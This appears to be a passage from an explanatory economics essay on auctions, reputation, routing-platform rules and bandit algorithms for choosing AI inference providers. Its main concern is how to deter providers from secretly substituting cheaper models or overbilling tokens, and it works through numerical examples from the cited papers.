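The auction creates 35 cents of extra surplus per query but leaves the user 5 cents worse off. The paper proves that total surplus is as large as possible, that the winner never loses money, and that the user gets the runner-up's score. The user's loss is consistent with these results because they don't guarantee the user as much as before.

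If the user could still buy from Provider 1 at its posted price, she could protect herself by setting a minimum score of $0.55. Provider 1 would still win, but she would pay $0.85. This protection fails if Provider 1 can withdraw its posted offer. Adding competition would help her far more, since a third provider with a score of $1.00 would leave her with $1.00.

The comparison also assumes a fixed price per token. If Provider 1 could set any price for this task, and Provider 2 were willing to sell at cost, Provider 1 would run its low mode and charge just under $0.90, nearly the same result as in the auction. So the waste comes from providers competing on the amount of computing while its price is fixed. The fixed-price assumption fits a provider with one price list for many kinds of task, but it fits less well for one that negotiates with large customers.

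### What the simulations measured

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated both systems using benchmark results for open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. In the main test, nine providers each offered a different Llama or Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A provider could write up to 64 answers to each question and submit the one that another model rated highest. The researchers took token prices from public listings, assumed that they were 25% above cost, and valued a correct answer at 0.8 cents. (The paper describes this as the value of one percentage point of accuracy, but its totals fit only the value of a correct answer.)

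Users in these simulations sometimes fail to choose the best offer. In the main version, a provider that offers a tenth of a cent more value than a rival gets about 2.7 times as many queries. The researchers based this error rate on measurements of how people play simple games. Their appendix also reports results for users who almost always find the best offer. The amounts below are in thousandths of a dollar per query.

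| | Market, typical users | Market, very careful users | Auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers written per question | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Price | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| User's gain | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Total surplus | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 19% comes from the market with typical users. If the providers had chosen the levels of computing that were best for everyone, the total surplus would have been 19% higher, at about 6.9. The auction raises the surplus further because the platform sends every question to the best provider.

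But most of the waste disappears when users choose carefully, so on this task a reliable comparison of providers' value for money might achieve nearly as much as the auction. On AIME, however, a set of competition maths problems that providers could answer by majority vote among several attempts, the auction raised total surplus from 8.6 to 9.3 even with very careful users. Those users' own gain fell from 8.1 to 7.6.

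The market's inefficiency was much lower, about 0.6%, when three providers offered small reasoning models on GSM8K. The auction roughly tripled the provider's profit in that case because the best model was well ahead of the others.

Users lost out most clearly in the test of reasoning models on AIME, where the price rose from 0.33 to 4.16 and the typical user's gain fell from 48.9 to 45.8. These figures are weak evidence because the researchers discarded outputs longer than 2,048 tokens, which left only about 3% of the AIME outputs. Still, they show the same effect as the two-provider example. Users shouldn't expect much from a second-score auction in which one provider has no close rival.

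### When nobody can see the promised quality

So far, the payment has depended on the quality the winner promised. If nobody checked the promise, Provider 1 could claim perfect accuracy, which is worth $2, and collect $2.00 − $0.50 = $1.50 while running its low mode for $0.25. Provider 2 could make the same claim, and the work would go to whichever provider exaggerated more.

An appendix to *Test-Time Compute Games* deals with this by changing the payment. The platform grades a random sample of the winner's answers once the work is done, and the user pays:

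payment = measured value of the answers − runner-up's score

The provider's average profit is the true value of its answers minus their cost minus the runner-up's score. The provider cannot influence the runner-up's score, so it maximises its profit by maximising value minus cost, which is the total surplus.

This makes the winner bear the full effect of its hidden action. Suppose Provider 1 also has a tiny model that costs 5 cents per query and gets 40% of answers right. Switching to it would save 20 cents per query, but the answers would be worth 60 cents less to the user, so the payment would fall by 60 cents. Provider 1 would lose 40 cents per query by switching, even if the user didn't know that the tiny model existed.

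A provider also gains nothing by exaggerating its quality. If Provider 2 promised perfect accuracy at its true cost of $0.50, it would win with a score of $1.50. But the user would pay it the actual value of its answers, $1.00, minus Provider 1's score of $1.15, so Provider 2 would owe the user 15 cents per query on top of its own costs. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that honest bidding is weakly dominant. It isn't strictly dominant because a provider that overstates its quality and its price by the same amount keeps the same score and profit.

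The rule is a competitive version of Holmström's remedy of renting the business to the agent. The winner receives the full value of its answers and pays a rent equal to the runner-up's score.

### When a wrong answer leaves the provider in debt

Limited liability is a problem for this auction, as it is for Holmström's remedy. In the two-provider example, a correct answer is worth $2, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the rent is $0.50. If the platform settles each answer separately, the user pays $1.50 for a correct answer and the provider pays the user $0.50 for a wrong one. At 70% accuracy, the user pays an average of $0.90 per answer, as shown in the table. But limited liability forbids the provider's payments to the user, and the appendix's proof doesn't account for that restriction.

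Stronger competition makes the problem worse. If the runner-up's score were $1.10, the winner would receive only $0.90 for a correct answer and owe $1.10 for a wrong one.

If the user forgave negative payments, a poor provider could win the auction and profit by overstating its quality. A third provider, for example, might have a model that costs nothing to run and is right 10% of the time. If it promises perfect answers at no charge, it scores $2 and beats Provider 1, the runner-up at $1.15. Under the full rule, it would lose an average of 95 cents per query. With negative payments forgiven, it would collect 85 cents for one answer in ten and lose nothing on the rest. The user would keep an average of about 12 cents per query instead of 50.

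Settling over a large batch removes much of the difficulty for an honest winner. Over 1,000 answers, Provider 1 would owe money only if its accuracy fell below 25%. The provider with the free model would earn almost nothing from a batch that size, but it wouldn't lose anything either, so it would have no reason to stay out of the auction.

With a deposit, the provider with the free model would lose money if it won. For a batch of 1,000 queries, Provider 1 would pay the runner-up's score, $500, in advance and then receive $2 for each correct answer. With about 700 correct answers, it would receive about $1,400 and be about $900 ahead before its own costs, which is the result the auction is designed to produce. The provider with the free model would have to deposit $1,150 and would get back about $200.

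Deposits tie up money, which is harder on small providers than on large ones. They also give the user a reason to cheat, because she saves $2 for every correct answer she marks wrong. Someone else, whom both sides trust, therefore has to do the grading.

If deposits are impractical, the user can pay less than the full value of a correct answer and make up the difference with a fixed fee. Paying $0.20 / 0.30 = $0.67 per correct answer is enough to deter Provider 1 from using the tiny model, so a fee of 20 cents per query plus $1 per correct answer would work. Provider 1 would receive the same average of $0.90 and never have to pay the user.

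With the weaker incentive, the user again has to know something about the provider's cheaper options, which the full-value rule made unnecessary. She also has to set the fee, and if she bases it on promised accuracy, the provider can profit by exaggerating. Provider 1's fee is 20 cents if it promises 70% accuracy. If it promised 100%, the auction price would be $1.50 and the fee would rise to 50 cents, so the provider would earn 30 cents more for the same work.

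### Bidding for incentive contracts

Laffont and Tirole (1987), in *Auctioning Incentive Contracts*, worked out how the fee and the incentive should depend on the bids when firms compete for a single project. Each firm has private information about what the project will cost it, and the winner can then invest in reducing that cost. The buyer's best auction makes honest bidding a dominant strategy and gives the winner a linear contract, which consists of a fixed payment and a share of any cost overrun.

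The fixed payment is larger when the winner announces a lower cost and when the second-lowest bidder announces a higher one. The winner's share of cost overruns depends on its own bid, and is larger when it announces a lower cost. The buyer has high-cost firms bear a smaller share because stronger incentives for them would make it more profitable for low-cost firms to claim high costs.

Suppose a provider's cost per summary is between $3 and $4, with every value in that range equally likely, and reducing it by *x* dollars takes unseen effort worth *x*²/2 dollars. A buyer that wants to spend as little as possible would make the winner bear a share of any overrun equal to 4 minus its announced cost in dollars. A winner that announces $3.20 therefore bears 80% of any overrun and keeps 80% of any saving.

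| Runner-up's cost | Share of overruns borne by the $3.20 provider | Its profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other bidder | 80% | $0.32 |
| $3.80 | 80% | $0.30 |
| $3.40 | 80% | $0.14 |
| $3.25 | 80% | $0.04 |

A close rival takes away nearly all of the winner's profit but doesn't change the winner's incentive to work, so adding bidders won't fix a contract that gives the winner too little reason to do good work. Competition does make a low-cost provider more likely to win.

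R. Preston McAfee and John McMillan also found, in *Competition for Agency Contracts* (1987), that a linear contract can be best when the bidders are risk neutral.

An AI user sees the quality of the answers rather than the provider's costs, so the counterpart of a cost overrun is a shortfall in quality. More importantly, competition can push the fixed payment as low as necessary in the classical models, but limited liability sets a minimum here. Suppose two identical providers bid for the hospital's original contract by offering to accept less than $5 per acceptable summary. At $4.50, the winner would earn $1.05 with the good model and $1.25 with the cheap one, so it would use the cheap one. The hospital therefore has to refuse bids below $5, and the winner keeps an average profit of $1.50 that its rival can't compete away.

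Combining an auction with payment for results can also leave the winner with no particular reason to make an effort. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to a Task Delegation Problem*, Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta (2020) consider a buyer who wants tasks done in a certain order and workers who each prefer a different order. The worker who reports the smallest mismatch with the buyer's order wins. When effort costs rise in proportion to the mismatch removed, the winner is paid the second-smallest reported mismatch minus any mismatch left in the finished work.

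Suppose the winner's mismatch is 6, the runner-up's is 9, and the winner spends 1 to remove each unit of its mismatch. If the winner removes four units, it receives 9 − 2 = 7, spends 4 and keeps 3. If it removes none, it receives 9 − 6 = 3 and keeps all of it. Dobakhshari and colleagues show that the workers report honestly and describe the outcome as socially optimal. But the winner earns the same either way, so that outcome depends on it choosing what is best for everyone when it has nothing to gain.

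### Learning about quality while collecting bids

The platform in these auctions needs a good estimate of each provider's quality by the time it pays. *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Patra, Damle and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who doesn't know which provider is best and has to find out by sending queries. This is a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns their quality only by trying them. The user sees some features of each query in advance, so she can learn, for instance, that one provider is better at programming and another at medical questions.

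Each provider privately knows its cost and submits a bid. For each query, the mechanism estimates the value of every provider's answer, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and subtracts what auction theorists call the virtual cost:

virtual cost = *c* + *F*(*c*) / *f*(*c*)

Here *c* is the provider's cost, *F*(*c*) is the probability that the cost is at most *c*, and *f*(*c*) is the probability density at *c*. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1, the virtual cost is twice the real one.

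Suppose the user already knows that Provider A's answers are worth $1.50 and Provider B's are worth $1.20, and both cost 40 cents. If the auction scores each provider by value minus twice its cost, A wins with $0.70 to B's $0.40. A could have bid up to 55 cents and still won, so it is paid 55 cents. If the auction subtracted costs only once, A could have bid up to 70 cents and would be paid that instead. Counting costs twice therefore lowers the price here, but it sometimes gives the work to a less efficient provider. Che's formula involves the same compromise when it under-rewards quality.

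The mechanism learns about quality by giving the providers turns. If its quality estimate for the provider whose turn it is remains too uncertain, that provider gets the query. Otherwise it mostly chooses the provider with the highest score, and over time it drops providers that are clearly worse. It updates its estimates only from the turns used for learning, so a provider can't influence what the user learns by changing its bid. A provider never receives fewer queries in total by lowering its bid.

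Setting the correct payment is harder because it depends on how many queries the winner would have received with every higher bid, and the user sees only what happened with the bids she got. Patra and colleagues adapt a method from earlier work on ordinary auctions. Before the queries begin, the mechanism has a small chance of replacing each bid with a random higher one. It pays each provider its original bid for every query the provider wins, plus a large bonus per query if it raised that provider's bid. On average, these payments are just enough to make honest bidding the best choice.

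Payments can differ greatly from the average, which creates risk for both sides. If the mechanism raises 1% of bids and the highest possible cost is $1, a provider that honestly bids 40 cents has a 99% chance of receiving exactly its cost on every query and making no profit. In the other 1% of cases, it receives $60.40 for each query it wins, and the user bears the risk of having to pay that much. Raising bids more often would shrink the bonus but send more queries to the wrong provider.

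In return, the user loses little while learning. Patra and colleagues measure regret against a user who knows every provider's quality from the start and always picks the highest score. They prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. According to earlier results they cite, truthful mechanisms without randomness do worse, with regret that grows at least as fast as the number of queries to the power of two thirds. Ignoring constants, regret after a million queries would be roughly 1,000 at the first rate and at least 10,000 at the second.

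The researchers tested the mechanism on artificial data with four providers. Regret, averaged across 40 runs, followed the predicted curve. The tests used no real language models.

The mechanism assumes there is no hidden action. Each provider's quality on a given kind of query is fixed, the number of tokens is given, and the provider chooses only its bid. If a provider could also switch models, the payment rule wouldn't discourage it, because the payment for a query doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. The learning rule wouldn't reveal the switching either, because a provider that knew the schedule could keep the user's estimate of its quality high by running its good model on the turns that count towards the estimate and its cheap model on the rest.

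## What reputation and learning rules achieve when a provider is chosen repeatedly

A hospital that needs summaries every month can threaten to take its future work elsewhere, which a one-off buyer cannot do. This threat requires no auction or payment by results, but it keeps a provider honest only if the future work is worth more to the provider than what it could gain by cheating until the hospital notices.

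### When future business outweighs cheating

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied a market in which no court enforces promises about quality. A firm can charge for high quality and deliver low quality for one period. Its customers then find out, tell each other, and never trust it again. The firm stays honest if the profits from selling honestly forever are worth more today than one period's profit from cheating.

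If the amount of work stays constant, the condition is simple. Let *m* be an honest provider's margin on each summary, *g* the extra profit per summary from secretly using the cheap model, and *r* the interest rate per month. For each summary that the hospital orders per month, honesty is worth *m* / *r* today, while a month of cheating is worth (*m* + *g*) / (1 + *r*). Honesty pays if:

*m* ≥ *g* × *r*

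The hospital's provider saves $2 per summary by using the cheap model. At an interest rate of 1% a month, a margin of 2 cents is enough to deter it from doing so, so a flat price of $3.02 would work.

The margin is this small because the provider is certain to keep an honest customer and certain to lose a cheated one. Suppose instead that each month there is a 10% chance that the hospital leaves for some unrelated reason, such as a better model elsewhere. The provider then discounts future profits as if the interest rate were about 12.2% a month. If the hospital also has only a limited chance of detecting a month of cheating, the required margin is divided by that chance:

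| Chance of detecting a month of cheating | Margin needed if an honest provider always keeps the work | Margin needed if the hospital has a 10% monthly chance of leaving anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $0.02 | $0.24 |
| 25% | $0.08 | $0.98 |
| 10% | $0.20 | $2.44 |

The hospital's original price of $5 leaves an honest provider a margin of $2, which is enough in every case but the last. Partial substitution can be more tempting than full substitution. A provider that cheats on a fifth of the summaries gains a fifth as much as one that cheats on all of them, so it does better if it is less than a fifth as likely to be caught.

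Price competition can remove a provider's incentive to deliver high quality. At the perfectly competitive price, which just covers the cost of high quality, a firm has no future profit to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler show that it will then always cheat, even if every customer finds out. Customers who foresee this will pay only for the minimum quality they can verify before buying. A hospital that bargains its provider down to $3 therefore loses the protection of repeat business.

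A cheating firm might also expand its output while its reputation lasts. Klein and Leffler find that some price above cost still prevents cheating unless the firm can expand by a very large amount. At an interest rate of 5% per period, it would have to add more than 20 times its honest output.

Other assumptions matter more for AI services. The model assumes that a firm that has cheated can't return to the same industry under a new name. That is realistic for a large cloud company, but a small reseller may be able to return just by setting up a new website. Klein and Leffler also note that the required margin rises if new customers haven't heard about past cheating or old ones forget it. And the threat of losing future business no longer deters cheating when the provider knows that the work is about to end, for example because it is retiring the model.

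The hospital can combine the threat with payment by results. At $4 per acceptable summary, the provider earns $1.00 on average with the cheap model and $0.60 with the good one, so the contract alone doesn't keep it honest. But cheating gains the provider only 40 cents per summary and risks its 60-cent margin on every future summary. Even with the 10% monthly chance of leaving, the provider stays honest if the hospital detects just over 8% of cheating months. The hospital pays $3.60 per summary on average, compared with $4.50 under the cheapest contract that works without the threat.

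### How routing platforms choose providers

A single hospital may take months to notice a decline in quality. A platform that handles many customers' requests can collect evidence faster and move a provider's traffic elsewhere within minutes.

OpenRouter, one such platform, passes requests to competing companies that run the same model. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, as it stood in October 2026, the default rule first favours providers without significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheapest of these, with each provider's chance proportional to the inverse square of its price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to be tried first as one that charges $3. The remaining providers serve as backups. Users can instead sort by price or speed, name particular providers, or exclude those that use lower-precision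 copies of the model.

On its own, this price rule rewards model substitution. Under inverse-square weights, a small provider whose price hardly affects its rivals' total traffic makes the most profit by charging twice its cost. If the good model costs $3 and the cheap one $1, the provider would charge $6 when using the first and $2 when using the second. The lower price brings nine times the traffic at a third of the margin, so the provider's profit triples.

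Other platforms mostly select on speed and availability. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* by default sends a request to the provider that generates the most tokens per second, but users can choose the cheapest one or set their own order. Vercel's *AI Gateway Provider Filtering, Ordering, and Sorting* describes a default based on recent uptime and the delay before a response. Smaller models usually run faster, so rules like these can also favour a provider that substitutes one for the model the user requested.

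OpenRouter has gone further for requests that let a model use outside software, such as a booking system. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, announced a rule that considers each provider's speed, its rate of errors in calling that software, and its benchmark scores. The rule places providers in three tiers:

- Providers with enough data and no abnormal results come first.
- Providers with too little data come next, which is where newcomers start.
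- Providers with unusually bad results on any of the measures go to the back.

Within a tier, the old ordering by price and other preferences still applies. OpenRouter recalculates the tiers about every five minutes.

Over roughly the first two days, the rate of software-calling errors fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 16% for DeepSeek V3.2, both open-weight models. DeepSeek's score on a simulated airline customer-service test rose from 69% to 74%. Oliva attributes most of the variation to faulty code for reading the models' software calls, and reports that lower precision alone had no measurable effect on the quality of those calls. The gains therefore don't imply that OpenRouter had caught anyone cheating.

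According to OpenRouter's current documentation, *Auto Exacto*, the platform sets the benchmark threshold two standard deviations below the providers' median score during roughly the first 21 days of testing a model. The threshold then stays fixed even if providers' scores change. This is a useful safeguard, because if the threshold followed the current median, providers could all switch to worse models together without any of them standing out. They could still lower the threshold by providing poor service in the first three weeks.

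Above the threshold, a better score doesn't earn a provider more traffic, so a profit-seeking provider would look for the cheapest service that stays just above it. It might also use its best model only for the tests, since one of the two benchmarks is a well-known set of science questions. The rule doesn't yet penalise padding either. Oliva says OpenRouter occasionally sees a provider use 30% more tokens than the median on the same tasks. When that happens, he says, it only investigates and tells the provider.

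A demotion can also be short, because the benchmark score covers a rolling 32-day window. If a provider improves, its bad results drop out of the score in about a month. This makes sense for honest mistakes, but it makes demotion a weaker deterrent to cheating. A margin of 2 cents would be enough to keep the hospital's provider honest if a month of cheating lost it the work for good. If it lost only the following month's work, it would need a margin of about $2.02, even with certain detection and no other reason to lose the customer.

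### How a learning rule chooses

Platforms design rules like these by hand. A user could instead use a bandit algorithm, like the one in Patra and colleagues' auction, to learn which provider to choose. One standard algorithm, EXP3, gives each provider a weight and picks at random, favouring those with larger weights. After a good result, it raises the chosen provider's weight, by more if it rarely picks that provider. It works even if an adversary chooses the results. Its regret, measured against the best single provider in hindsight, again grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so it is on the order of 1,000 after a million queries.

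This guarantee takes the providers' results as given. It compares what the user received with what the best provider was offering at the time, which may be much less than that provider could have offered.

### How providers can share the market

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly learning rules can serve the user. In the paper's model, the user chooses one provider each round. That provider produces some value, passes part of it to the user and keeps the rest. The user sees only what she receives. For AI services, the part the provider keeps could be the money it saves by running a cheaper AI system.

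In their example, the user runs EXP3 with two providers. The first produces a value of 1 whenever she chooses it and the second produces 0.8. If they compete, the first can pass on slightly more than 0.8, which the second can't beat, and win nearly all the work. If neither passes on anything, EXP3 has no reason to prefer either and uses them about equally. The average results per round are:

| | First provider | Second provider | User |
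| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| They share the market | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both providers do better by sharing. The user receives nothing, yet her regret is zero, because the other provider wasn't offering anything either.

Each provider is still tempted to offer a little and take all the work. If providers can see what their rivals pass on, they can prevent this with a threat. Each passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and from then on passes on everything it produces.

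Suppose both providers produce 1 per round and one of them breaks the arrangement. From then on, it can profit only in rounds when the user picks it despite a better offer from its rival. In those rounds, the amount it keeps is what the user loses by not choosing the rival. This loss is her regret, which the algorithm is designed to keep small. Over a million rounds, a provider that breaks away can gain only about as much as the algorithm's regret limit, while sharing earns it about half a million. Low regret therefore protects the user against an adversary but also makes the providers' threat effective. Braverman and colleagues prove that any low-regret algorithm can leave the user with nothing in this way.

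Providers can share the market even if they see only whom the user picks. With two providers, each follows these steps:

1. It counts how often the user has picked each provider, and works out from the user's algorithm which one she is more likely to pick next.
2. If it is behind in the count and less likely to be next, it offers a tiny amount.
3. Otherwise it offers nothing.
4. If it ever falls too far behind, it concludes that the other has broken the arrangement and passes on its full value from then on.

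The tiny offers steer the algorithm back towards an even split. The two providers need to know the algorithm well enough to predict its choices, but they don't have to talk to each other.

The user's average revenue approaches zero slowly as the number of rounds grows. With a million rounds and the smallest regret limit the theorem covers, the tiny offer is about 0.06, so the user could receive up to about 61,000 in total. That is far below the roughly 800,000 she would get if the providers in the example competed. But each provider would wait until it was about 366,000 picks behind before retaliating, so the proof does not rule out a considerable gain from cheating on the other provider. The theorem is therefore more convincing for very long relationships than for a million queries.

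Sharing equally also fails if one provider is much better than the rest. With ten providers, the best one in the example would earn 0.1 per round by sharing and 0.2 by competing with a rival that produces 0.8, so it would stop sharing. The proof requires the gap between the best two providers to be no more than the best one's value divided by the number of providers. Two providers can avoid this problem by giving the better one more of the work. If they produce 1 and 0.3, the better one can take 77% of the rounds and earn 0.77, compared with 0.7 from competing. The paper leaves open whether larger groups can always find such a division.

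*Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar equilibrium, in which each provider receives about the same number of queries and the user's revenue stays low no matter which low-regret algorithm she uses.

These results show that a bad equilibrium exists, but not that providers will reach it. Braverman and colleagues left open whether the same algorithms also have equilibria that are good for the user. None of these papers tests the strategies on AI companies. Still, some market conditions would make sharing easier. For example, OpenRouter publishes benchmark scores for each provider, which helps buyers but also lets providers monitor each other's quality.

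A user can limit the damage by including an option that can't join the arrangement. Suppose she can run an open-weight model herself and get a net value of 0.3 per query. Her algorithm's regret guarantee also covers that option, so over many queries she averages at least nearly 0.3 per query, whatever the other providers do. Braverman and colleagues propose a different rule that secures her roughly the second-best provider's value.

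### When competition raises effort

Collina and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about repeated selection. In their model, the user pays by results and offers every provider the same contract in every round. The payment must rise with the value of the result, but each extra dollar of value can't add more to the payment than the one before, so a fixed percentage qualifies. In each round, the user picks a provider or an outside option worth zero, and the chosen provider privately decides how much effort to make.

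The selection rule must be monotone, meaning that a better result from a provider never lowers its chance of being picked later. Suppose an answer produced with effort e, between 0 and 1, is worth e dollars and costs the provider e²/2 dollars. A provider with guaranteed work and a 30% share of the answer's value would choose an effort of 0.3. It would receive 9 cents, spend 4.5 cents and keep 4.5 cents, while the user would keep 21 cents.

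Suppose the work isn't guaranteed, and each extra 0.1 of effort adds 2 cents to the provider's expected future profit by making the user more likely to pick it again. The provider would raise its effort to 0.5. It would earn only 2.5 cents on the current answer but gain 4 cents in future profit, and the user would keep 35 cents.

The same argument holds in general. If a provider puts in less effort than it would with guaranteed work, it can increase its current profit by working harder, and under a monotone rule, working harder can't reduce its future work. So it never chooses less effort than it would with guaranteed work, and it may choose more.

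This lets Collina and colleagues use a more demanding benchmark than ordinary regret. The benchmark is what the user would have received if she had guaranteed all the work to the best provider, allowing for how the guarantee would have changed that provider's behavior. They prove that the shortfall against this benchmark, called policy regret, is no larger than the limit on the selection rule's ordinary regret, even if the providers' expectations about the future are wrong.

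The proposed algorithm learns slowly. With two providers and results worth at most $1, its policy regret averages at most about 8 cents per query over a million queries and 2.6 cents over 100 million. These are worst-case limits, but 8 cents is a lot compared with the 21 cents the user kept in the example.

### A running account for limited liability

Percentage contracts can require the provider to pay the user. Collina and colleagues give the example of a college endowment that pays a fund manager 10% of its returns above those of an index fund. If the manager does worse than the index, he owes the endowment money. Similarly, suppose a correct AI answer is worth $1 to the user, a wrong one costs her $1, and the provider's share is 10%. The provider would then owe her 10 cents for each wrong answer, but under limited liability it can't be required to pay.

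In their solution, the user keeps a running tab, adding or subtracting the provider's share after each answer, and pays nothing until the end. With 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, she would pay the provider $40. With 400 correct and 600 wrong, the provider would owe her $20, and she would forgive the debt.

Forgiveness creates a problem, because a provider that is deeply in debt near the end has little reason to work. The user therefore needs a selection rule with low swap regret, meaning that she couldn't have done much better by replacing any one provider with some other option every time she picked it. Hiring nobody is one such option and is worth zero, so no provider can have lost her much in total. If her swap regret is at most $50, a provider's total results are worth at least −$50 on average, and its expected debt is at most $5. Collina and colleagues use this bound to show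 that forgiveness changes the providers' incentives only slightly.

The rule must also be monotone, which excludes one well-known algorithm for limiting swap regret. Collina and colleagues adapt a newer algorithm that is monotone. They prove that its average swap regret approaches zero, but their theorem gives no specific rate, so a user can't tell from it how many queries she would need.

They acknowledge another drawback: the provider has to wait until the end for all its money. For an AI company that pays for computing every day, this amounts to a large unsecured loan to the user. Paying the provider along the way would require a monotone rule that keeps swap regret low from every point onwards, and they didn't know of one.

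### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers use different contracts. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a provider loses a dollar for every dollar of value it passes on to the user, so its only reason to pass anything on is to win future work. Under the contract of Collina and colleagues, the provider also has a reason to work on the current answer.

The benchmarks also differ. In the example with values of 1 and 0.8, a provider with guaranteed work would pass no value on to the user. By that benchmark, a user who receives nothing from two providers sharing the market has no policy regret. The value of a guarantee of low policy regret therefore depends on the underlying contract.

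Finally, Collina and colleagues assume that providers don't react to what their rivals have done. They prove that an equilibrium without such reactions always exists, but not that providers will choose it. The assumption rules out market sharing, which depends on each provider watching the others and retaliating.

Payment by results can limit the harm even if that assumption fails. Suppose two identical providers share the hospital's work and each uses whichever model earns it more per summary. At $4 per acceptable summary, they would use the cheap model and the hospital would keep an average of $4.00 per summary, compared with $7.20 if competition for future work led them to use the good model. At $5.50, the good model earns the providers more per summary, so the hospital keeps an average of $5.85 whether they compete or share the market.

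## A mechanism that secures the second-best provider's service over many queries

Two providers whose answers are worth 1 and 0.8 can share the market and leave a user who follows an ordinary learning rule with nothing. Braverman and colleagues also designed a rule that gives the same user about 0.8 per query. It resembles Vickrey's second-price auction, except that providers bid by giving the user value.

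### Bidding by handing over value

Each provider knows the average value of its own answers, but the user doesn't. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The user tries each provider once and treats the value it passes on as its bid.
2. The user tells the highest bidder what the second-highest bid was. It then sends that provider nearly all the remaining queries, as long as the provider passes on exactly that amount each time.
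3. A winner that does so throughout gets one free query, on which it can keep everything. Every losing provider also gets one.
4. Every provider then gets a few more free queries, and a higher bid in step 1 earns more of them.

In the example, the first provider passes on 0.8 per query and keeps 0.2. If it ever passes on less, it gets none of the remaining queries. With a million queries, the user gets 0.8 on all but about seven.

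Step 4 is there because a provider has to pay its bid in step 1, whether or not it wins. Without a reward, it would bid low to save money. The number of free queries in step 4 is a constant plus the natural logarithm of the bid. If a provider's answers are worth *μ* on average, bidding *w* costs it *w* and adds *μ* × ln *w* to its later profit. The difference is largest when *w* = *μ*. The second provider's average profit, if it loses, is as follows:

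| Bid | Kept in step 1 | Free queries in step 4 | Total profit, with the free query in step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.570 |
| 0.80 (honest) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.600 |
| 0.95 | −0.15 | 1.17 | 1.587 |

Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy. To set the constant, the user has to know a lower limit on the providers' average values.

A buyer of AI services couldn't use this version, because one answer reveals little about a provider's average. Braverman and colleagues also give a version with a longer trial of *T*^(2/3) queries per provider, where *T* is the user's total number of queries. They designed it for markets where some providers are honest, meaning they pass on everything they produce. The user gets roughly what the best honest provider offers or what the second-best strategic provider offers, whichever is higher.

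That version has to allow for luck in the trial. With three providers and a million queries, the allowance is about 1.19 per query, which is more than any answer can be worth. It falls to 0.1 only when the user has about seven billion queries.

### A market where honest providers earn nothing

Cao and colleagues adapt this longer version to AI services. Each provider has a public price per token and secretly chooses how much of it to spend on computing, from nothing to the full price. It can also report more tokens than it generated, at no cost to itself.

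In this model, an honest provider spends the whole price on computing and reports the true number of tokens, so it makes no profit, and any profit a provider does make comes from dishonesty. According to Klein and Leffler, a firm always cheats at this competitive price. Cao and colleagues therefore let the winner profit from the difference between its own honest service and the runner-up's, rather than trying to make providers fully honest.

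First-best utility is what the user would get by sending every query to the best provider, if that provider were honest. Second-best utility is defined the same way for the second-best provider. Suppose three providers each charge $10 per million tokens, and their honest answers average 5,000 tokens, so an average answer costs the user 5 cents. If the three providers' answers are worth 90, 80 and 70 cents to the user, the gains per query are 85, 75 and 65 cents. The second-best utility over a million queries is then $750,000.

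The proof needs two assumptions about what happens when a provider spends more per token:

- The user's gain, after paying for an honest count of tokens, rises at no less than some minimum rate.
- The value of the answer rises at least as fast as the total cost of producing it.

The second assumption is more doubtful. The hospital's good model costs $2 more than its cheap one and succeeds 40 percentage points more often. If an acceptable summary is worth $12, the good model adds $4.80 of value and the assumption holds. If a summary is worth only $4, the good model adds $1.60 and the assumption fails.

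### The four phases

The designer chooses a number *ε* between 0 and ½, and each provider's trial lasts *T*^(2*ε*) queries. With a million queries and *ε* = 0.3, each trial lasts about 3,981 queries. The table applies the mechanism to the three providers above, assuming that no answer can be worth more than $1 or be longer than 38,058 tokens, the limit in the paper's simulation.

| Phase | Who gets the queries | Number of queries | What the provider is expected to do |
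| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | Every provider | 3,981 each | Serve honestly |
| Main phase | The provider with the best trial | About 890,000 | Match the runner-up's trial average |
| First reward | Every provider, but the winner only if it passed the check | 3,981 each | Its worst |
| Second reward | Every provider, according to its trial | About 29,700, 27,600 and 25,500 | Its worst |

The rules hold back the remaining 3,000 or so as a reserve.

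At the start of the main phase, the user tells the winner what average gain it has to deliver. After the first 3,981 queries of that phase, the user checks the running average after every query. It ends the phase if the average falls too far below the target. The permitted shortfall is:

tolerance = (*R* + *p* × *L*) / 3 × *T*^(−*ε*) × ln(*K* × *T*)

Here *R* is the most an answer can be worth, *p* the price per token, *L* the longest possible answer and *K* the number of providers. The longest answer costs 38 cents, so the tolerance is $1.38 / 3 × 0.236, or about 11 cents per query.

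In the reward phases, each provider can bill 38 cents for a worthless answer. The user has to allow this because honest providers earn nothing in the trial, and in this model the user can reward them only by sending them queries. This costs the user less than it might seem, because a provider with no future work to lose will cheat on its last queries anyway. The mechanism uses that cheating as payment for earlier good behaviour.

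### Why providers follow the plan

The proof works by backward induction, finding the best choice in the last phase first and then moving back one phase at a time.

In the reward phases, a provider's actions don't affect how many queries it gets, so it spends nothing on computing and bills for the longest possible answer.

In the main phase, a winner can cheat as much as possible for 3,981 queries before the check starts. It then loses the rest of the main phase and its first reward. That reward is also 3,981 unchecked queries, so the winner gains nothing by cheating early instead of waiting. If it completes the phase, it also keeps any profit it makes along the way. The check's tolerance protects the winner from failing through bad luck. Under the paper's formulas, a winner that aims exactly at the target has less than one chance in a trillion of failing in this example.

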